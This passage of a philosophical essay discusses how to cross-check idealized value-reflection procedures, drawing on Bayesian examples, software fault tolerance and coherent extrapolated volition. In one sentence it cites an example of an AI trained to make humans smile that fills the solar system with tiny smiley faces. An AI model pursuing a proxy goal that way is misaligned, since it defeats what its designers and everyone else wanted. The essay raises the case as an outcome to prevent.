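Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer gave a different reply in 2012. They argued that selection can't easily explain the belief that everyone's welfare matters equally, because acting on it would often mean helping strangers at the expense of one's relatives. They therefore think this belief survives Street's argument even if our preference for relatives does not. This suggests that we could run A without any judgments that selection would clearly have favoured. If the answer stayed the same, evolution would be a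 less likely explanation of it. But people would disagree about which judgments to remove, and belief in equal treatment might itself be a by-product of evolved habits of cooperation.

Street rejects realism but does not conclude that all our values are mistaken. Street thinks that what is valuable depends on our attitudes. On that view, the evolutionary origin of a person's values isn't a fault in them, just as the origin of a taste for sugar doesn't make sugar taste bad. A realist and a subjectivist can therefore agree about everything that A, B and C share but disagree about whether it is a fault.

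### Adding procedure D

The preference for tidy theories is easier to test. Suppose the teams suspect that A, B and C returned yes only because each rewards simple theories, and "more total welfare is better" is a very simple theory. They add procedure D, which shows the person several hundred pairs of possible populations and describes life in each in detail. The person says which population should exist, and nobody asks for a reason or principle. D answers the original question from the person's judgments about the pairs most similar to it.

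Suppose the teams give the following probabilities to three explanations of the agreement between A, B and C, and estimate how likely D would be to return yes under each:

| Explanation | Probability before D | Chance that D returns yes | Probability if D returns yes | Probability if D returns no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's values favour yes | 50% | 85% | 72% | 18% |
| A, B and C reward simple theories | 35% | 10% | 6% | 76% |
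| Another shared cause | 15% | 85% | 22% | 5% |

If D returns yes, the teams can nearly rule out simplicity as the explanation. But the probability of another shared cause rises from 15% to 22%. D uses the same simulation of the person as the other procedures, so it would repeat any error in the simulation. To test for such an error, the teams would need a procedure that questions the actual person.

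If D returns no, the teams should strongly suspect that the three yeses depended on the preference for simplicity. Biologists reached a similar conclusion about mesosomes, bag-shaped structures seen in early electron microscope images of bacteria. According to Schupbach, the structures appeared only with some ways of preparing the samples, which convinced biologists that the preparation was creating them.

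D's "no" would not prove that creating the trillion people is wrong. Some philosophers think simple theories are more likely to be true, and they would say D is the faulty procedure because it ignores simplicity. In the simulated trolley example, reducing the weight on systematicity was enough to change the verdict, and the model had no standard for choosing that weight. D could show that the population question depends on a similar choice, but it could not show how to make that choice.

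D may also have a fault of its own. Most people can't picture a trillion of anything, so the person might not take the numbers into account. Suppose D would return yes only 30% of the time even if the person's values favoured yes or there was another shared cause. After a "no", the three probabilities would be 45%, 41% and 14%, close to the original 50%, 35% and 15%. The teams would learn very little from the "no", because they would have expected it whichever explanation was true.

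A cleaner test would be to rerun A without the reward for simplicity, keeping everything else unchanged. If the answer changed from yes to no, removing the reward would be the only possible cause apart from chance. This would not show whether B and C also depend on simplicity, so the teams would ideally run both tests.

### Questions with trusted answers

The teams can also test procedures on questions whose answers they already trust. To find out whether D can handle large numbers, they could run it on the choice between saving a trillion people and saving ten billion from the same painful disease. If D didn't reliably choose the trillion, its "no" on the population question would deserve little weight.

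Trusted questions are most useful when a suspected fault would lead to the wrong answer. Suppose a surgeon could secretly kill a healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. Almost everyone is confident that the surgeon must not do it, although a simple rule of saving as many lives as possible would favour it. If A, B and C all approved of the killing, the teams would have good reason to think that the procedures give too much weight to simple theories. Asking whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun would be less useful, because almost any theory gives the right answer.

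Passing such tests is only modest evidence that a procedure will do well on hard questions. A procedure that is wrong on nearly 6% of questions whose answers people trust would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 50 right on a test of 50 such questions. Its error rate could be much higher on the population question, which is controversial because it is unlike those questions.

The trusted answers also come from the same culture and evolved intuitions as the procedures. Athenian scholars might have included "slavery is acceptable" among their trusted answers, and would then have rejected a procedure that produced the right answer. Modern teams can start a procedure with the values of an Athenian slave owner and test whether it leads to the conclusion that slavery is wrong. But they know which answer they want, so they could keep adjusting the procedure until it produced that answer.

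### The cost of variety

Agreement may be more convincing when the methods differ, but the most different procedures are not always the best ones to compare. A coin toss is completely independent of A, B and C, yet its agreement with them is not evidence that they are right. Harris makes the related point that two climate models that differ only in how they represent clouds may cover more of the important uncertainty than two that differ in many unimportant ways.

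Procedures that nobody finds plausible also cause false alarms. Suppose the teams add ten such procedures, each of which independently gets 20% of questions wrong. At least one would be wrong on 89% of questions. If the teams investigated every disagreement, they would waste most of their time, and if they stopped investigating, they might miss a disagreement that pointed to a real problem. Counting the ten procedures' answers as votes could be worse, because they would outnumber those of A, B and C.

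The teams can avoid much of this drawback by adding an unusual procedure only to test a particular explanation, and by writing down in advance what each result would mean. D only needs to be likely to return yes if the person's values favour yes, and unlikely to do so if the other procedures agree because of their bias toward simplicity. It doesn't need to be a good way to answer moral questions in general.

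### When unanimity lowers confidence

In the earlier example of a possible flaw in the simulation, fifty unanimous yeses were less convincing than three. Confidence can start to fall much sooner, as in Gunn and colleagues' example of witnesses picking a suspect from a police line-up. Suppose a witness picks the suspect 50% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 10% of the time if the suspect is innocent. There is also a 1% chance that the line-up is so biased that every witness picks the suspect, perhaps because the suspect is the only person in handcuffs. Before any witness sees the line-up, the probability of guilt is 50%.

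If n witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of this is 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.01 for a guilty suspect and 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.01 for an innocent one. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the probability of guilt:

| Witnesses who all pick the suspect | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 52% |

If all ten witnesses pick the suspect, this suggests that the line-up was biased, in which case their agreement gives no information about guilt. If only five of the ten picked the suspect, the line-up could not have been biased in this way, and the probability of guilt would be over 99%. Gunn and colleagues mention an ancient Jewish rule with a similar logic, under which a unanimous court could not convict someone of a capital crime.

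A rarer bias delays the fall in the probability of guilt but doesn't prevent it. If the chance of a biased line-up is 1 in 10,000, the probability peaks at 99.7% after four witnesses and drops to 91% after ten.

Reflection procedures should sometimes disagree, especially on hard questions, so unanimous agreement can be evidence of a shared fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a group of procedures shares a fault that makes them all return yes, and that without this fault each would independently return yes 80% of the time. If three procedures all return yes, the probability of the shared fault rises to 18%. If ten do, it rises to 51%, and an eleventh yes from a similar procedure would raise it to 56%. But suppose the fault is a preference for simple theories, and the eleventh procedure, D, would return yes only 10% of the time if the fault were present and 80% of the time if it were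 not. A yes from D would then lower the probability of the fault to about 11%.

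## What to do when procedures disagree

Suppose B had given the same answer as C, so that only A supported creating the trillion barely happy people. The teams could take a majority vote, act only where all three procedures agree, postpone irreversible choices, or find and fix the cause of the disagreement and then rerun the procedures. They can combine some of these responses, but each relies on a different assumption and can fail in a different way.

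### Taking a vote

A majority vote among three procedures always gives an answer to a yes-or-no question. That answer is likely to be right if the procedures are usually right and seldom make the same mistakes. If the question has no single right answer, the result depends on which procedures somebody happened to write. For example, if only A says "yes", adding two variants of A could turn a two-to-one "no" into a three-to-two "yes".

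Votes on connected questions can also contradict each other:

| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does each barely happy life make the world better? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| If so, would a trillion of them be better than ten billion excellent lives? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the trillion lives be better than the ten billion? | Yes | No | No | No |

Each procedure gives consistent answers, but taking the majority answer on each question means accepting two premises and rejecting the conclusion that follows from them. Someone who did this would have no coherent view to apply to the next question about population.

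### Acting only on agreement

The second response is to act only on what the procedures agree about. Yudkowsky has explained that this is what "coherent" means in "coherent extrapolated volition".

Requiring agreement protects against independent mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose three procedures are each independently wrong on 10% of questions. A majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of them. If the teams act only when all three agree, they act on 73% of questions and are wrong on 0.1% of all questions. Now suppose the procedures all make the same mistake on 5% of questions and have independent error rates of 10% on the rest. The vote is then wrong on 7.7% of all questions, and teams that act only when all three agree are still wrong on 5.1%.

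Partial agreement can still be useful. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of a person's plausible idealized selves would devote their resources to eating bricks. If so, doing that would be a mistake for that person, even if no single idealized self has the authority to say what they should do instead. Similarly, Arbital suggests that nearly everyone's extrapolated self might object to being turned into paperclips.

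Shared rejections like these rule out a huge number of futures, but few that anyone is considering. A, B and C would all reject a world of brick-eaters and perhaps an empty world too, but that doesn't help someone choose between the trillion people and the ten billion. Shared rejections are more useful when an outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI trained to make humans smile fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The teams could know that they should prevent this without settling the population question.

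Shared rejections can also help people choose a method. Carlsmith points out that people who can't agree on a voting rule may still all reject one that would make everyone lose horribly. A person might reasonably think that any of their idealized selves would create a better world than they would without further reflection. If so, following any of the procedures would be better than ignoring them all, although this gives no reason to choose A over C.

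Yudkowsky suggests requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying it.

However, a high standard for action can block good proposals. If ten procedures each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good proposal, all ten will accept it only 35% of the time. The proposal's opponents could block it by adding more procedures. Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky worried that rules like these could make it too hard to move beyond the programmers' first attempt. If people have to compromise on every change, it will be almost impossible for them to abandon that requirement.

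### Waiting, and what it costs

Engineers have built systems that respond to disagreement without working out which program is wrong, and Knight and Leveson describe two. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, which are movable surfaces on the wings. The system continuously compared the programs' outputs and disconnected if they differed by more than a set amount for longer than a set time. Backup procedures still allowed the aircraft to fly and land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, two programs controlled signals and points, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

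These responses worked because both systems had a safe state. A red signal delays passengers, but a stopped train is safe whichever program made the mistake. Some systems have no safe state. Sommerville (2004) explains that an aircraft flown entirely through computers can't switch them off in flight. Airbus gave one such aircraft three primary flight computers and two secondary ones, so that after a failure the pilot would still have the controls needed to land.

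A civilization can't pause while it chooses its values, because people continue to be born and to die, use up resources and change their institutions. The closest thing to a safe stop would be a way of life that is tolerable according to all the procedures and keeps the main alternatives available. Yudkowsky similarly recommends that an AI that finds several stable outcomes of reflection keep acceptable routes open and not choose between them itself. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. For example, the AI could call a programmer or shut down, though shutting down is only safe if the world can manage without it.

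In the population example, people could begin with the ten billion, because later generations could add more people but could not humanely undo the creation of a trillion. But if A is right and the welfare figures are for one generation, each generation of waiting loses 200 billion units of welfare. The ten billion might also get used to their excellent lives and refuse ever to give them up, and then waiting would have settled the question in practice.

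Whether to wait depends on how much people would learn and what could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose the right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one 20, and people who choose now have a 60% chance of being right. The expected value of choosing now is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. If another thousand years of reflection would raise the chance to 80%, the expected value would be 84, provided no catastrophe destroyed both options first. With a 1% risk of such a catastrophe per century, the chance of avoiding one for a thousand years is about 90%, so waiting is worth about 76. With a 3% risk, waiting is worth only about 62, and choosing now is better. Waiting and choosing now are equally good at a risk of about 2.1% per century.

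### Finding where A and B part

The fourth response assumes that the disagreement has a cause that the teams can find. They can look for it in four steps:

1. Rerun both procedures to exclude noise.
2. Give both procedures the same inputs.
3. Find the first step at which they part.
4. Decide whether that step contains an execution fault, a design fault or an optional value judgment, which is a choice that sound procedures could make either way.

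Suppose procedure A returns yes in 90 of 100 runs and procedure B in 14 of 100. One run of each will then disagree 79% of the time, far more often than two runs of the same procedure, so chance doesn't explain the disagreement.

The teams next compare inputs and find that the question given to A described the trillion lives as "barely happy", while the one given to B called them "barely worth living". When both procedures get the first wording, B's total rises from 14 to 22. The difference in wording therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement.

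For the third step, the teams can borrow a method from software. In *Guard*, Sosic and Abramson describe a relative debugger, which runs two programs side by side. The user specifies which parts of the programs' internal states should match, and the debugger checks whether they do. This is especially useful when programmers have modified a program and want to know where the new version starts to behave differently.

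A and B have less in common than two versions of one program, so the teams have to create points at which to compare them. For a diagnostic run, they could present the same 64 arguments in the same order to the person in A and the copies in B, and ask everyone the same ten questions after each argument. If the two procedures never agree again after they first differ, the teams can find the first difference in six comparisons by checking the answers after argument 32, then after argument 16 or 48, and continuing to halve the range. If the procedures differ, agree and then differ again, this search may find a later difference instead of the first, and the teams would have to check every point.

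Suppose A and B diverge after argument 23, which is that nobody can picture a trillion lives, so intuitions about them are unreliable. The person in A gives up the intuition that the trillion lives would be worse, but most of B's copies keep it. To test whether this matters, the teams rerun B and make the copies give up the intuition here. If B now returns yes in 88 of 100 runs, this step explains nearly all of the remaining disagreement. If the number of yes answers stays at 22, the difference did not affect the result, and the teams need to examine later steps.

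If the step does matter, the team has to find out why the copies kept the intuition. The records might show that half the copies never heard argument 23, although B's specification required all of them to hear every argument. That would be an execution fault, and the team could run B again as specified.

Alternatively, every copy may have heard the argument, but the specification had the same copy speak first in every discussion, and that copy always defended the intuition. If most copies give up the intuition when a different copy speaks first, the answer depends on the order of speakers. Both teams would probably accept this as a design fault and change the specification to vary the order.

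The cause could also be a difference that neither team considers a mistake. Procedure A makes the person resolve every conflict between a principle and a judgment by revising whichever they trust less. Procedure B lets a copy of the person leave a conflict unresolved until the final vote. If no fact about the person settles which approach is better, the choice between them is an optional value judgment and there is nothing to repair. The teams should report that the answer is yes if the person has to resolve every such conflict, and no if they may leave some unresolved. The person may find it easier to decide how to treat these conflicts than to answer the original question.

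A realist might insist that one of these approaches is worse at finding the truth and so has a design fault. The diagnosis would still be useful, because the realist and the subjectivist could argue about one rule instead of two whole procedures.

### How repair can destroy the signal

Repairing procedures until they agree can make their agreement worthless as evidence. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) shows how this happens with separately written programs. Earlier models treated such programs as finished products, but Popov and Littlewood modelled what happens as testers find and remove faults. They found that testing can make each program more reliable while leaving the programs less diverse, so that a larger share of their remaining failures coincide.

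The worst case occurs when testers look only for disagreements and two programs that fail together always give the same wrong output. Suppose each program fails on 10% of inputs, and both fail on 2%. They disagree on 16%. The testers investigate every disagreement and correctly repair whichever program is wrong. Each program now fails on only 2% of inputs, but they are the same inputs, so comparing outputs can reveal no more errors. Before the repairs, when one program was wrong, there was a 20% chance that the other was wrong too, and now it always is. A system that fails only when both programs fail still fails on 2% of inputs, as it did before the repairs.

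Repairs to reflection procedures could do even less good, because the teams have no answer key to show which procedure to change. Suppose A and B have the same error rates as these programs. The teams settle each disagreement by changing one procedure to match the other, and half the time they change the one that was right. A and B end up agreeing on every question, but both are still wrong on 10% of them, and there are no disagreements left to signal the errors.

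Testing can make programs more alike even if the testers know the right outputs. Popov and Littlewood compare testing two programs with a shared set of tests and testing each with its own separately chosen set. Suppose half of all sets would expose every fault that affects a particular input, and the other half would leave a program with a 20% chance of failing on it. With separate sets, each program has a 10% chance of failing, and both fail 1% of the time. With a shared set, both fail 2% of the time, because a set that misses the faults in one program also misses them in the other.

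A clarification sent to every team can have a similar effect. If one team asks what "create" means in the population question and a coordinator sends everyone the answer, the teams can no longer reveal that the word is ambiguous by interpreting it differently. If the coordinator's answer is wrong, every team will make the same mistake.

Popov and Littlewood note, however, that if tests are hard to design but easy to run, it may be better to run all of them on both programs. This makes the programs more alike, but removing the extra faults can more than make up for it. If the programs were written by different methods, sharing tests could even produce a more reliable pair than using separate sets, although nobody knows when to expect this.

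The simplest safeguard is to reserve some questions before the repairs begin. If procedures A and B agree on 98% of the questions used during repair but only 80% of the reserved ones, the teams have probably fitted the procedures to particular questions. The reserve has to be large enough to reveal remaining disagreement. Two procedures that still disagree on 5% of questions have about an 8% chance of agreeing on all 50 questions in a reserve. The reserved questions also work as a test only once, because if the teams revise the procedures after seeing the results, they have used those questions for repair.

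If both teams have adopted the same mistaken principle, A and B would agree on the reserved questions too, so those questions can't reveal the mistake. The teams can guard against this by keeping another procedure out of the repair. Its designers should not learn how A and B differed or what the teams changed. If the repairs bring A and B together but both still disagree with this procedure as often as before, the repairs may only have made A and B more alike. The teams should also keep the original versions of A and B to measure how much of the new agreement came from the repairs.

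Another safeguard is to fix the rules for revision before anyone sees a verdict. For example, the rules could let a team change a specification only if it can describe a defect without mentioning the verdict. The person who classifies the defect should not know which answer the change would favour. The rules could also limit the number of revisions. If each revision has an independent 20% chance of producing agreement by luck, ten revisions have an 89% chance of producing it at least once.

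Yudkowsky suggests that programmers avoid biasing the rules towards their own views by asking what general advice they would give a cautious programmer whose values they reject, and then following that advice themselves. A's team could propose the revision rules it would want C's team to follow, and C's team could do the same for A's. Neither team would be likely to tell the other to keep revising until it got the answer it expected.

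### The regress of checkers

Deciding that a step was a design fault also takes a procedure, and that procedure could be faulty too. The software architecture site arc42 warns of this problem in systems that compare several programs. A faulty comparator can corrupt every decision, so engineers should keep it simple and verify it separately. The method they use to verify it may need checking as well.

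Carlsmith describes a problem for someone who wants an ideal procedure to define what is valuable. For every step of reasoning, one can imagine copies of the person who check whether it was a mistake. Their checks also consist of steps, which need further copies to approve them. No step can go ahead until copies approve it, and there can always be another layer of copies. If the person declares some layer final, they can still wonder whether they would have approved of stopping there after more thought.

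A practical check doesn't have this problem, because it only needs to be better than the available alternatives. Suppose 30% of procedures have a fault, and a checker removes 60% of faults but introduces a new one into 5% of sound procedures. The share of procedures with a fault falls to 15.5% after one check, 10.4% after a second and 8.6% after a third, and further checks would never bring it below 7.7%. The first check is clearly worthwhile, and the teams can probably stop after the third.

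These figures are based on the assumption that each checker finds different faults. If they all miss the same kinds of fault, the second and third checks will help much less. The teams can measure how good the checkers are by planting faults in copies of A and B and counting how many each checker finds. This would partly meet Yudkowsky's rule that people should trust nothing until they see that it works better than they do. But it would only test the checkers on kinds of fault that the teams had thought of.

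A regress can also settle by itself. Suppose A gives the trillion lives a rating of 80 out of 100 and B gives them 20. The teams can't decide whether to take the average, which is 50, or to be cautious and go only a quarter of the way up from the lower rating, which gives 35. They are just as unsure how to choose between 50 and 35, so they apply the same two rules to those numbers and get 42.5 and 38.75. The next round gives 40.6 and 39.7, and the results keep getting closer to 40. The teams never have to decide which rule is right. But this doesn't work with every pair of rules. If one rule always took the lower rating and the other always took the higher, the teams would be stuck with 20 and 80.

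### Could someone just compute the answer?

Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would avoid irreversible choices while it worked out its values. A sceptic might object that anyone able to manage such a period safely would not need it. They would have to protect people's thinking from harmful influences without blocking helpful ones, and to tell the two apart they would need to understand reflection so well that they could probably calculate where it would lead.

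Even small decisions would raise this problem. Suppose someone complains that they have less influence on the debate because they hate posting on social media. If the managers compensate for this, they are deciding how humanity should reflect, but if they don't, people who enjoy posting may end up shaping the future. Managers who dealt with every such complaint would control the reflection so closely that they could have calculated its outcome instead.

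One reply is that participants may care about making the decision themselves. An AI could simulate a civilization as it reflected, predict what its members would eventually decide, and use those predictions to help them from the start. If the simulated people were real, they would still make their own choices, but the process could use far fewer resources and involve less suffering than a long reflection in the physical world.

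The objection is a good reason to predict the results of reflection where possible, since waiting has serious drawbacks, but it is less persuasive as a case against cross-checks. The teams could discover that half of B's copies never heard an argument, even if no one knew what those copies would have concluded from it. Anyone who calculated the final answer would also have to specify what they were calculating. Their calculation would be another reflection procedure, and a second team that calculated the answer separately might get a different result.
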